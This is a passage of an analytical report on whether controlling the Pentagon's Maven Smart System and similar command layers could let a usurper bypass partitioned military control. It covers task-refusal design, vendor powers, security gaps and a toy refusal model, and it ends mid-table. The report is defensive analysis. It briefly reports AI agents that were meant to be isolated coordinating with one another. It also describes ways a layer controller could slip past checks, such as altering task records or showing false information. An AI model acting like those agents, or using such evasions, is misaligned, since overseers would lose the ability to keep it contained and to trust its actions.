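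The $2.3 billion figure comes from *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The Joint Fires Network, which has had its own program office under Air Force leadership since October 2025, probably accounts for much of the difference from the $2 billion figure, but the published totals do not break this down. ISS Tracker's *Pentagon seeks $2.3 billion for Maven AI battlefield system*, a reposted SpaceNews article, gives the same $2.3 billion as a five-year total. That conflicts with the Pentagon's plan to request more than $1.9 billion for Mission Command Applications in each of the four years after 2027, which would bring the total with the 2027 request to at least $9.6 billion.

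The one-year MSS request exceeds the entire limit on the 2024 contract, which may be one reason Feinberg decided to buy through the Army's larger agreement. 3DTested's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, a copy of a Tom's Hardware article, values that agreement at $10 billion, but this figure covers Palantir's work for the Army generally and doesn't measure spending on MSS. The fiscal 2027 amounts are Pentagon requests, and Congress may approve less.

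### Functions connected so far

A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that a platform for situational awareness and a platform for command and control are "two fundamentally different things". This distinction is similar to that between fusion and orchestration. The official was waiting to see how far the Pentagon would turn MSS into a command platform.

In the message announcing wider access to the Maven Smart System (MSS) in October, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*, the Marine Corps wrote that MSS supports "all Joint functions". US doctrine lists seven: command and control, information, intelligence, fires (attacks with weapons), movement and maneuver, protection, and sustainment, which includes supply. The evidence of actual use is much stronger for some functions than for others.

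Targeting is the clearest case, because commands used MSS for it throughout the Iran war. For fires, some of the best evidence comes from neighbouring systems. *C3BM takes lead on Joint Fires Network* (Blumenstein, 2026), an Air Force account, describes how that network puts fires tasks into a common data layer. In a March 2026 exercise that included simulated long-range strikes, Army special forces passed targeting data from a commercial network, through an Army division's systems, to a Marine Corps weapon. *Closing the Sensor-to-Shooter Gap, One Dynamis Serial at a Time* (DVIDS, 2026), a Marine Corps story on the military's media service, calls what the Marines are building a "digital orchestration layer" and reports that they cut the time needed to clear the airspace by up to 80 per cent by sharing rockets' flight paths digitally.

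Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* reports that Cameron Stanley's office is working to add other kinds of data, covering readiness, supply chains and budgets. The layer in the table is MSS unless another system is listed.

| Function | Data visible in the layer | Tasks issued through it | No public evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | In use: drone video, satellite images and detections | Palantir advertises satellite tasking | US forces routinely directing sensors through MSS |
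| Targeting | In use: targets and their status | In use: staff move targets through review and match them to weapons | How often reviewers reject a recommendation |
| Fires | In use: available weapons | Demonstrated in MSS; the Joint Fires Network also handles fires tasks | How many weapons accept orders directly from MSS |
| Logistics | Partly in use: supply status | None reported | Supply or transport orders sent through MSS |
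| Readiness | In use: Marine situation reports; wider data planned | None reported | Orders about training or repairs sent through MSS |
| Budgeting | Planned | None reported | Spending decisions made through MSS |
| Personnel | In use: troop records | None reported | Postings or promotions handled through MSS |
| Nuclear command | None reported | None reported | Any link between MSS and nuclear forces |

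The logistics row is changing quickly. GAO reported that the CDAO had joined two large data systems so that planners could immediately see whether a proposed operation would run into supply problems, and that some combatant commands had adopted this. But in September 2026 Stanley said that the Pentagon was not good at connecting its supply data all the way back to procurement. The Iran war had shown that planners needed better forecasts of their munitions stocks over the following 90 days. Even with those stocks visible in MSS, a supply officer who approved each delivery separately could still refuse ammunition for an unlawful strike.

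A usurper might use personnel records to find out who serves in a unit, though not to transfer anyone. It is not public whether MSS holds enough detail for this, and "troop records" could mean little more than headcounts.

The claim that every combatant command uses MSS covers Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces. The public record is consistent with a strict separation between MSS and the control of those forces, but does not prove one. Strategic Command also plans, analyses intelligence and works with the other commands, so its staff can use MSS without connecting it to nuclear weapons. GAO lists a separate Nuclear Command and Control System that links the president to the forces in a nuclear event. When DefenseScoop asked the combatant commands about MSS, Strategic Command referred the questions to the Pentagon, which declined to comment.

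The Army is building another layer, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), to replace command systems that each had their own network and hardware. In June 2026 it chose the defence company Anduril to lead work on the common data layer. The Vanguard USA's *Anduril wins up to $1.8B Army deal* reports a five-year contract announced in October and a plan to equip I Corps, a large formation in the Pacific, by the end of 2027. Two divisions have tested NGC2. Army leaders called a July test in the California desert a success but conceded that the hardware performed poorly in the heat. Munoz, in *Pentagon budget 2027*, puts the Army's fiscal 2027 request for NGC2 and a related communications program at $3.7 billion, separate from the request for MSS.

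Having two layers, NGC2 and MSS, could give a divided force some protection, since a person who captured one would not automatically have the other. But both use software from Palantir. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* lists Palantir's Foundry platform as part of the NGC2 data layer, alongside software from Anduril and a smaller company, Raft. The Army also wants its systems to exchange data with those of the other services. If NGC2 and MSS come to accept orders as well as data from each other, having two layers would offer much less protection.

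### NATO, Ukraine and China

NATO acquired a version of Maven in March 2025, according to 3DTested. The purchase alone doesn't show which functions the alliance has connected, or whether its commanders send orders through the software. NATO's members keep their own armed forces and decide which units to place under alliance command, so the alliance could share a common picture with many more forces than any NATO commander can task. Under the Pentagon's October 2024 requirements, US systems should be able to give direction to allied forces as well as inform them. Stanley told a conference that his office was working with the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and "a few" other allies in NATO and Asia to understand what they need.

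Ukraine's forces use Delta, a system developed in Ukraine that puts reports from drones, satellites and observers on a shared digital map, so it is at least a fusion layer. 3DTested reports that in 2022 US forces also used Maven, the American fusion layer, to supply Ukrainian forces with target coordinates. The Ukrainian batteries still took their orders from Ukrainian commanders.

There is even less public evidence on China. Demarest (2024), in *Pentagon's CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say*, describes a Chinese concept called Multi-Domain Precision Warfare as either China's own version of CJADC2 or a countermeasure to it. The difference matters for control within China's armed forces, because a Chinese version would connect their own sensors, commanders and weapons, whereas a countermeasure could consist mainly of ways to break American connections. This description, from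 a US trade publication, is not enough to establish which of these China has built, or whether a single headquarters could issue orders through it.

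## Does controlling the layer mean controlling the parts?

The argument that whoever controls the layer regains unified control has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Partitioning protects a government because a usurper needs several functions, and the holder of each can refuse to supply it.
2. The layer connects those functions, and their holders act on what it sends them.
3. Someone who controls the layer can therefore use all the functions without persuading each holder.

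The first premise fails if the usurper needs only one function, or if the holders would all have made the same choice anyway. The second premise is harder to assess, because it combines five conditions that can be true or false separately:

- The layer reaches every function the usurper needs.
- Its controller can issue tasks as well as see data.
- Connected units and systems comply with properly formed requests.
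- They cannot readily detach and act independently.
- Control lasts long enough to matter.

There is fairly good public evidence of how far the Maven Smart System (MSS) software reaches, but little on whether whoever controls it could make military units act.

### Which functions a usurper needs

Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A general who wants to hold the capital for a week needs to know where the government's leaders and loyal units are, have some troops or drones near them, and keep everyone else out. He can do without the budget system, and probably without most of the supply system, because units carry some fuel and ammunition. The missing logistics links in MSS therefore offer less protection than they would in a long war.

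The data he would want most are being added to the system. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September that MSS was expanding into force disposition, meaning where units are and how commanders have arranged them, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). It is less clear how far the software reaches forces operating inside the United States. The National Guard matters here because state governors normally command it and can call it out at home. A photograph in U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* shows a member of a National Guard Bureau operations team who uses and teaches MSS in Arlington, Virginia. A Kentucky National Guard artillery brigade has also used Maven, but to pass information from an Air Force headquarters to its fire-control staff in Jordan. Neither case shows that Guard units receive tasks through MSS at home.

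If the layer doesn't cover a function, whoever controls that function keeps a veto, provided the usurper needs it and can't find a substitute. Suppose a general is trying to seize power, and the only helicopters near the capital take their orders by telephone from a colonel who distrusts him. The general could control every satellite and still be unable to move his troops in time. But if he can move them by truck, the colonel's refusal delays him by only an hour or two.

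The government's defenders also have to learn that a coup is under way, find the plotters and coordinate a response. A usurper who can prevent this needs fewer troops of his own, even if the defenders would never obey him.

### Seeing, cutting off and giving orders

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) describe a similar kind of power in the world economy. They argue that global networks tend to grow into hubs and spokes because each new user gains most by joining where the others already are. A state with authority over a hub can read the information that passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch everyone else. The state can also limit or penalize others' use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

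A state that can obtain a hub's data cannot always cut others off from the hub. Banks use a messaging service called SWIFT to send one another payment instructions, and by 2016 it carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year for some 11,000 institutions. When the United States and its allies agreed, they could both obtain SWIFT's data and have a country's banks cut off. On the internet, the United States could make companies hand over data without its allies' consent, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other countries be cut off. Farrell and Newman therefore argue that a state's power over a hub depends on its laws and institutions as well as on the shape of the network.

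In a military layer, anyone whose account can view everything has the panopticon effect. That person could learn where each brigade is and what other commanders are planning, but could not move any forces. An administrator who can close accounts or block data has the chokepoint effect, and could leave a loyal brigade without information about the capital when it needed it.

Neither effect amounts to tasking authority. Those who control SWIFT can stop a bank's payments but cannot order the bank to lend money. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor exploits its network position to gain a bargaining advantage. An actor with that advantage still has to bargain, while a general who can task units through the layer does not. Tasking authority is a third power, which the theory was not designed to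 explain, and a layer may give whoever controls it any combination of the three.

Anduril's *Command agents and operate on tasks* describes separate functions in Lattice, another military layer, for creating tasks, watching all the tasks in a given environment and requesting a task's cancellation. An armed force could in principle let an officer watch tasks but not create them.

Accounts of MSS mostly describe passing targets to units that then fire. In a January 2023 exercise described in the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, the corps's fusion cell sent targets to an artillery brigade at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. The targets arrived in the brigade's own fire-control system, AFATDS, and the brigade carried out the live fire. The Pentagon describes a later exercise in which a rocket-launcher unit received "targeting data" through MSS while it trained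 to load and deploy from a transport aircraft. Sandboxx News' *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* goes further, reporting that Maven sent "fire orders" to a rocket launcher in 2020 and can communicate directly with weapons.

The difference between targeting data and a fire order may be small in practice. A battery that has agreed to fire at whatever the corps sends will treat coordinates as an order, but if its commander first asks what is there, the same message is only a request. The software looks the same in both cases, so whether the controller has tasking authority can't be determined from its features alone.

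If he does not have it, he cannot turn the separate parts into one force, but he could still combine a small force of his own with the power to watch everyone else and cut them off. Given how few troops some coups have needed, this seems a more realistic near-term danger than one person directing every weapon.

### Whether connected units comply

Palantir has not published how the Pentagon's copy of MSS handles a refusal, but Anduril has published instructions for connecting equipment to Lattice. Anduril's *Tasks overview* defines a "taskable agent" as a service, asset, group or human that can accept and perform tasks, so the software can represent both a drone and a lieutenant as taskable agents.

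Each agent comes with a catalogue of the tasks it can perform. According to older documentation from Anduril, Lattice does not send an agent tasks outside its catalogue, so a drone with only "investigate" and "visual identification" in its catalogue would never receive an order to strike. The catalogue limits the kind of task but not the place or purpose, so a drone that can be sent to investigate an enemy radar can also be sent to investigate an opposition leader's house.

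When a task arrives, the agent reports receiving it, acknowledges it, confirms that it will carry it out and then begins. Anduril's *Integrate an agent* tells programmers that an agent "isn't obligated to accept every task" and explains how it can report a rejection. The guide recommends checking whether the agent is able to do the job. A drone with fuel for 200 kilometres should reject a target 300 kilometres away. Because this check doesn't cover whether a task is lawful, the same drone would pass it if someone sent it to attack the supreme court ten kilometres away.

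The guide's sample program skips even that check and reports that it has started each task as soon as the task arrives. A teaching sample is weak evidence of how weapons in service behave, but it does suggest that components comply by default and that a supplier would have to add any test of whether an order is lawful. Forethought similarly observed in 2025 that developers designed military AI only to follow instructions, and that human operators were responsible for keeping it within the law.

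Every Lattice task carries a record of the operator or program that created it, which could help a supplier build a better test. An agent could compare the name in the record with a list of people allowed to give it tasks. This would stop many intruders, but it would not stop a commander who is on the list, and someone with enough control of the layer might alter the record.

If units do refuse requests, the layer only makes asking faster, and partitioning still provides most of its protection. That speed does help the person asking, because he can quickly try another unit after one refuses.

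### People who approve and carry out strikes

Many readers will object that people, not MSS, choose the targets, approve them and fire the weapons. Palantir itself says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax. The Kentucky brigade's account is consistent with this, since operations staff there check a target against the commander's objective before its data go to AFATDS. A Tom's Hardware article reposted by SoylentNews adds that the defence act for fiscal 2026 declares targeting and launch authorization "inherently governmental". In US law, that phrase means work that officials may not hand to contractors. The declaration would make it unlawful for a platform vendor to order a strike, but it would not limit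 a general or a president.

The objection accurately describes US forces in 2026. Nobody can control the Army just by controlling MSS. But partitioning works only if the people in the chain know enough to recognize an order they should refuse, and if their refusal stops at least part of what was ordered.

Knowing enough is hard at the pace of a modern air campaign. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), an AFP report, cites a CSIS estimate that US forces were striking 300 to 500 targets a day in Iran after the first three weeks, or one every three to five minutes, day and night. Many teams shared the work, so this pace doesn't show that anyone was careless, but a false target slipped into the queue would have been one among hundreds. Targeting cells have also become much smaller, so a plotter would have fewer people to deceive or recruit.

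Some steps may stop involving people before others do. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who led the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, planned for Maven to begin sending commanders entirely machine-generated intelligence by June 2026. He said that "no human hands" would take part in those reports, according to the same Tom's Hardware article. The plan covered only reports, so people would still decide whether to fire, but they would have fewer colleagues to ask where the information came from.

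How much a human operator protects the government also depends on how close she is to the target. A rocket crew may be tens of kilometres away and know only the target's coordinates, but an infantry company told to clear a parliament can see what the building is, whatever the screen shows. Seizing power usually takes a lot of close work, such as holding buildings and arresting ministers, and the people who do it are the hardest to deceive through the layer. The objection is therefore strong for troops on the street and much weaker for long-range weapons and surveillance. It would lose most of its force if robots did the close work too.

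### Leaving the layer

A brigade that suspects a coup could disconnect from the layer and follow its own commander. But Farrell and Newman explain that users seldom leave a hub, because anyone who leaves alone loses contact with everyone who stays, and a rival network is of little use until many others have moved to it.

Banks created SWIFT to avoid depending on a competitor's hub. In the 1970s, a large New York bank was promoting its own messaging system, so a group of European and US banks built SWIFT as a cooperative instead. So many banks joined that in 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT held a monopoly position in international payment messages. The United States and its allies later used that position against Iran. Shared ownership protected the banks from one competitor but did not prevent governments from using the hub for their own purposes. Putting a committee in charge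 of an armed force's layer could likewise protect against control by one member without preventing others from using the layer for their own purposes.

The Pentagon is making it harder to leave MSS. Stanley told a cybersecurity summit in September that the system has already replaced "six, eight, ten" others, Defense One reported. A unit cannot fall back on a program that no longer runs. The Army also plans to build MSS into its training and education, so in ten years many officers may never have run an operation without it.

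For now, some units could still operate without the layer. An artillery brigade with AFATDS, its own observers and its own radios could disconnect from MSS and still hit targets its observers can see. A headquarters that relies on satellites and other services' intelligence would immediately lose most of its picture of the situation if it disconnected. During a coup, soldiers also want to know what other units are going to do, and even the artillery brigade would find that harder to learn after disconnecting.

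If most units can detach easily, controlling the layer gives little power over them once they realize that someone is misusing it. But removing the layer would not guarantee that AI systems stay separate. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated and coordinated with one another.

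### If the layer fails, or control is brief

Depending on one platform is also risky for a usurper. If his plan runs through MSS and an engineer shuts it down, he may lose all the functions it joins at once. On this view, joining the functions makes a coup more fragile, and the country can rely on someone to shut the platform down.

Shutting down the layer would stop new orders but would not recall those already sent. Anduril warns programmers that an agent may miss tasks if its connection drops silently, and it offers a regular signal, sent every 30 seconds by default in one version of the software, so that the agent can detect the loss and reconnect. In Lattice, cancellations also travel through the layer to the agent, which can accept or reject them. After a shutdown, a drone that had already begun its task would not receive a cancellation.

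The defenders would lose the layer too, and the faction may have planned for this with paper maps, spare radios and an agreed timetable. Units loyal to the government would have had no warning. Much then depends on what units do when the layer shuts down. If their standing orders are to wait for instructions, the shutdown produces the inactivity that a few prepared battalions need. If each unit reverts to its own commander and moves to protect the government, the faction will probably fail. The objection therefore works against a usurper who has only the layer, but it is much less convincing if the usurper also has a small force of loyal troops.

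How long a usurper needs to control the layer depends on what he wants to do with it. The plotters in Forethought's scenario of a hacked AI adviser might need it for only a few minutes, long enough to spread their false message. Getting other people's weapons to fire would take longer. During the January 2023 exercise, the corps and Central Command put a sensitive target through its special review within two hours, according to the Field Artillery Association. A usurper who had to pass that review would probably need control for at least an afternoon. To govern through the layer, he would need it for months, which would give his opponents time to close accounts, replace administrators and build an alternative.

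If he loses control too soon, he can't follow up his first orders or correct mistakes. But he will keep some of what he gained even after the administrators restore everyone's passwords. He may have copied the location of every loyal unit, and a general may already have been killed.

### A toy model of refusal

A simple model shows how much the conditions matter. The probabilities are invented, so only the comparisons mean anything.

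Suppose a coup needs four functions: surveillance, targeting, transport and fires. A different person holds each, and each refuses with probability 0.5, independently of the others. The plotter succeeds only if all four comply:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or 6.25%

If all four are connected to a layer that they always obey, only the layer's controllers can refuse. If those controllers decide as one body and also refuse with probability 0.5, the chance of full compliance rises to 50%, eight times as high. If transport stays outside the layer, the plotter must also persuade the transport commander, and the chance falls to 25%.

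Endpoint checks help even if each is fairly weak. Suppose all four functions are connected, but each tests its orders independently and refuses with probability 0.3:

0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.12, or 12%

Each check would need a refusal rate of about 41% to restore the original 6.25%. That is lower than each holder's original 50% because the controllers can also refuse.

These figures are for a plotter who has to win over the controllers. If he is the controller, he doesn't need to do that, and every probability that includes that step doubles, as the right-hand column shows.

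| Arrangement | Plotter must persuade the controllers | Plotter controls the layer himself |
|---|---|---|
| All four functions obey the layer | 50% | 100% |
| One function stays outside the layer | 25% | 50% |
| Four independent endpoint checks | 12% | 24% |
| Four endpoint checks that rely on the same data | 35% | 70% |

In the last row, the four checks all draw on one source, so they either all pass or all refuse, which makes them equivalent to a single check with a 0.3 chance of refusal.

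A layer can also weaken partitioning without taking away anyone's right to refuse. Suppose two holders can each perform a given function, and the layer offers a task rejected by the first to the second. If each holder independently has a 50% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is 75%, and the chance that this happens for all four functions is about 32%. With three holders for each function, it is about 59%. A plotter without a layer could also ask around, but each conversation would take time and might expose him. Adding suppliers helps to prevent one of them from corrupting everything, but it also gives a plotter more people to ask. In a real force, those who refused might also warn the government or fight.

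The layer's effect depends on how independent the holders were to begin with. If all four would always have made the same choice, the chance of full compliance without a layer was already 50%, so partitioning gave no protection for the layer to remove. Real commanders are probably somewhere between full independence and perfect correlation, since they have similar training, follow the same news and watch one another for signs of who will win. If they act as a bloc half the time and independently the other half, the chance without a layer is about 28%. The layer then makes full compliance less than twice as likely, compared with eight times as likely if they always act independently.

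The model also treats each holder's willingness to refuse as fixed, although it depends on what the holder believes. Suppose the layer has no tasking authority but falsely shows everyone that the coup has already succeeded. If that lowers each holder's chance of refusing from 0.5 to 0.2, the chance that all four comply rises from 6.25% to about 41%. A layer that only informs people could therefore help a plotter nearly as much as one that everyone obeys.

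## Who controls the layer in practice?

The plotter in the toy model either controlled the whole layer or had to win over whoever did. In practice, several parties share control of the Maven Smart System (MSS). The president and his commanders can order a strike, but they depend on Palantir's engineers, who have no authority to order one, to change the software.

Control of a layer consists of at least seven powers, and the table shows who appears to hold each one in US forces. The last three rows are the least certain because the CSIS explainer on MSS does not cover the system's servers, its activity logs or the terms for ending the service.

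| Power | Who appears to hold it | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Give lawful orders | The president, the defense secretary and military commanders | Which units would treat a message from the layer as an order |
| Grant access | Administrators, under rules that senior officials set | Whether the vendor's staff also have administrator rights |
| Edit the ontology and ranking rules | Military staff for many settings; the vendor for the underlying software | Who must approve a change that affects every command |
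| Change the code | The platform vendor, and outside developers for their own applications | Whether the program office can inspect and reject an update |
| Host the servers | A cloud host for the machines; Palantir for the data software on them | Which host, and what its staff can see or stop |
| Read the logs | Not established for MSS | Who can read or delete the record of what users did |
| End the service | The Pentagon, by ending the contract; perhaps also the vendor or host | Whether Palantir could switch MSS off, legally or technically |

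A company that runs the MSS servers may have no account in the system, but it could stop the software by switching them off.

Within the government, the powers are less separate than they look in a list. From 2022, the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, paid for the MSS licences and managed the text functions, while the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced the computer-vision models. Deputy Secretary Feinberg could end that division with a single memo in March 2026.

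NGC2, the Army's own layer, has a similar structure. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes four parts (applications, data, computing infrastructure and communications), each with its own program manager. But all four managers belong to the same acquisition office, so one senior official could instruct all of them.

### Renting the software

In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) write that taxpayers paid to develop MSS, but that Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to US forces and their allies. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a conference that he would rather pay for a licence than own software, according to Defense One. He said that the vendor then handles development, and his office can keep improving the product while the licence lasts.

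An owner of software can read the code, hire another company to change it and keep using it after a dispute with the developer. A licence holder can do these things only if the contract allows it. The Pentagon owns its data but licenses MSS. If the licence ended, it would still have the records of every truck and report, but it might not have working software to connect them.

A dispute in early 2026 showed that Pentagon officials could demand a change to MSS but needed Palantir to make it. The Pentagon ordered its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. An anonymous source cited in Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* said Palantir would have to replace the model in MSS and rebuild parts of the software.

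Toh and Mullins conclude that renting leaves the military with little ability to oversee the models, algorithms and data pipelines behind its decisions. That is plausible, but buying the code would not be enough, because an agency without engineers cannot inspect code it owns. They accept this, and want the government to pay the upfront cost of rebuilding its own expertise, starting with the systems that handle battlefield data. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposes a more modest remedy in The Record's *Pentagon grapples with securing AI as it moves toward autonomous warfare*: "We have to write better contracts." He argues that the existing ones suit hardware that stays the same, not software that constantly changes.

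### What open interfaces leave closed

An open interface is a published set of rules for connecting other companies' software to a platform. In 2024 the CDAO announced a plan of this kind for MSS, called Open DAGIR (Open Data and Applications Government-owned Interoperable Repositories). Breaking Defense's *Open DAGIR* describes its three parts:

- **Data infrastructure.** The government owns and controls the data, while Palantir builds and operates the software that manages them. Other contractors can use the data when their programs need them.
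- **Mature applications.** The Pentagon buys licences for proven programs that a whole command or department will use for years. MSS was the only example an official named.
- **Competitive environment.** A command describes what it needs, companies compete to supply it, and the winning program reaches users quickly. It may later earn a long-term contract or disappear.

In theory, the Pentagon could replace Palantir as the operator of the data infrastructure, the supplier of MSS, or both. A credible threat to do so would limit how far the company could exploit its position.

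The Army's experience suggests that it is easier to keep suppliers competing over applications than over the data layer that connects them. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the Army requires an open architecture for NGC2 so that any supplier can provide upgrades. The Army also had Anduril and Lockheed Martin test rival versions in two divisions, and officials told GAO that using several vendors allowed them to revisit their choices. Soldiers tried more than 90 technologies at a test in July 2026, but by then Anduril had won the common data layer under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Lockheed would help implement Anduril's product. This was to be expected, since the Army wanted a common data layer and two incompatible ones would not have provided it.

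The Pentagon's wider policy is the modular open systems approach, which requires contractors to build systems from replaceable parts with published interfaces. In *The U.S. Military Risks Letting Contractors Define How It Sees the Battlefield*, an article in the national security publication War on the Rocks, Kamien (2026) calls this policy a genuine advance. He says the law now requires it for major defence programs and gives the government stronger rights to data. But he objects that it governs how systems exchange data, not what the data mean. Two platforms can meet every requirement while each relies on its own vendor's private ontology.

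An open interface can bring in dozens of suppliers while the platform's vendor still decides what all of them treat as hostile. Suppose the interface includes a yes-or-no field called "hostile", and the vendor changes the rule for entering "yes" from two independent reports that agree to a single report. The field's name and format stay the same, so every connected program keeps working and no interface test fails. But one company's drones and another company's weapon-matching program will now receive many more targets. Neither supplier has changed anything, and they may not find out why the number rose.

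Kamien worries that such changes will increasingly happen by accident. An AI coding assistant tidying up a program might merge two thresholds or rename a category whose label has a meaning in military doctrine. He also imagines a regional analyst who sees that an adversary is preparing to attack, while a platform calibrated for a different adversary gives no warning. Because the categories are proprietary, she cannot show her commander where the software's assumptions differ from her own.

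Kamien is the founder and chief executive of Mind-Alliance Systems, which sells intelligence and wargaming products to national security clients, and he discloses an interest in who wins defence contracts. His main point does not depend on his credibility, since a rule about a message's format doesn't fix the meaning of its contents. His account of current practice needs more caution. He writes that vendors' engineers may improvise categories and that, in his experience, most senior leaders assume the categories come from published doctrine, but he gives no contract terms or records from MSS to support this.

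Palantir's manuals also suggest that vendors don't fully control the definitions. According to the manuals, customers can write their own target lists, object types and actions, so military staff can probably edit much of the ontology in MSS. However, if the definitions work only inside Palantir's software, the Pentagon can change what "hostile" means but would have to rebuild the definition if it changed vendors.

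The government has begun to develop shared definitions. The University at Buffalo (2024) reported an agreement that directs defence and intelligence agencies to use open-source ontology standards. According to Kamien, Congress used the defence act for fiscal 2026 to set up a body under the chief data officer to develop shared definitions, but its work does not yet cover the command platforms that most need them. He proposes a Joint Ontology Board of operators, intelligence officers, engineers and outside scholars, with the power to approve definitions and thresholds and reverse any change. Such a board would take power away from vendors, but it would divide that power only if the people who command the forces could not also choose and dismiss its members.

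### The Army's warning about its own prototype

Assigning powers on paper achieves little if the software does not enforce them. On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, a chief technology officer at the Army's headquarters, wrote a memo about the early NGC2 prototype that Anduril was building with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. Chiulli wrote that the Army lacked the visibility and controls to keep the platform secure, and that people seemed to be rushing to add capabilities "without actual oversight". Pomerleau first reported the memo for Breaking Defense in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

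BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters report, gives the details:

- **Access control.** Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, whatever the user's clearance or need.
- **User monitoring.** The prototype kept no log of what users did. "We cannot control who sees what," Chiulli wrote, and "we cannot see what users are doing".
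- **Unverified software.** The platform hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 serious vulnerabilities in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment.

Chiulli wrote that the Army should treat the platform as "very high risk" because an adversary might gain lasting, undetectable access. A disloyal officer could have done even more easily, using his own account. He could have looked up any unit in the system, whether or not it concerned him, and investigators would have had no record of his searches. Before the end of the month, Anduril published an account of soldiers using the platform, NGC2, to fire 26 live howitzer missions in Colorado.

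Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, replied that the memo was part of a process that had helped the Army sort and reduce the vulnerabilities. Collins (2025), in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, reports him saying that the Army addressed the problems immediately. According to an aggregator's summary, Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, he said that most of the fixes took days or weeks and that one application still needed work. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot of a normal development process. Palantir replied that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, which may well be true. The flaws that Chiulli counted were in outside companies' applications, and the complaints about access and logging concerned NGC2 as a whole.

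By August 2026, Army officials were describing a stricter process. Every application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it in operations, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), and Army Cyber Command has assessed the platform's defences alongside its tests. These steps directly address unverified software, but they show less about whether the platform now limits what each user can see and records what each user does. The assurances on those points come from the Army and Anduril, which both have an interest in the program's success.

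The memo also shows an internal check working, because an Army official bluntly criticized an important program. But that official worked for Garciga, the Army's chief information officer. The U.S. Army's *Army System Authorization and Access Request Policy* (2025), which Garciga signed eleven days before the memo, requires anyone who wants an exception to its rules to apply to the chief information officer. Someone who controlled that office could both approve an exception and pressure the person most likely to object.

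### Allies and remote shutdown

An ally that licenses MSS depends on a foreign company and on that company's government. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) describes two cases in which customers lost a commercial service. In 2022, Ukrainian sea drones carrying explosives toward Russian warships in Crimea lost their connection to the Starlink satellite network and washed ashore. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX operates Starlink, had decided not to activate the service there, and Ukraine had no way to compel him. In 2026, the satellite company Planet Labs announced that it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone at the White House's request. Its customers could also do little about the decision.

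Gupta considers quiet degradation more insidious than an open shutdown. A provider could slow a model's responses, make it less accurate or replace it with an older version, and then blame a technical fault. The risk is plausible, but Gupta documents no case of a government doing this to an ally. An ally could run the same test images through its software every week and look for a drop in accuracy, but this would not catch a change that affected only live operations.

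An ally could also stop receiving some information even while the software worked properly. CSIS describes a feature of MSS called Machine-Assisted Disclosure, which tracks US rules on sharing secrets with foreigners and automatically sends approved material to partners' networks. If Washington tightened the rules, an ally would receive fewer reports, and its officers might think that little was happening.

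An ally that keeps the servers at home is only partly protected, because the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities require American companies to produce data they store abroad. The ally also needs the right to change what it has bought. India owns French-made Rafale fighter jets, but France withheld the source code for their radar and mission computer, so India needs French permission to fit its own weapons.

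Gupta wants contracts to prohibit providers from withdrawing service on their own during a conflict, and to require them to disclose any significant change in a model's accuracy. The prohibition would have helped Ukraine's sea drones if Ukraine's contract had covered Crimea. But the same prohibition could oblige a company to keep serving an allied army whose generals had turned against their own parliament.

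### Defiant vendors and compliant ones

The same conflict arises inside a single country. If a vendor's executives opposed a war and secretly raised the threshold for flagging targets, the government would want to detect the change and reverse it without the vendor's help. But a president might also lose an election and refuse to leave, with the support of his defence secretary. If the secretary told the vendor to give his staff access to every command's data and to close the accounts of several generals, the instruction would come from the vendor's lawful customer, with the right signature. The engineers might carry it out without realising what it was for.

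A defiant vendor can do serious damage to a war effort, but it has no troops, and soldiers would have no duty to obey it. The government could also prosecute its executives. A defence secretary has lawful authority over the forces, and a compliant vendor can give him the technical skill he lacks. As long as people do most of the fighting, the two together are probably a greater threat to constitutional government than a defiant vendor. That could change if robots replaced soldiers and a vendor had secretly made the robots loyal to itself.

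Most proposals for controlling vendors focus on defiance. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Silicon Valley can't own the Pentagon's kill switch* argues that the US government must keep the authority to stop a critical AI system, freeze an approved version, return to an earlier one, and continue operating if its relationship with the vendor breaks down. The table shows how such remedies could work in each situation.

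| Remedy | If the vendor defies the government | If a faction directs a compliant vendor |
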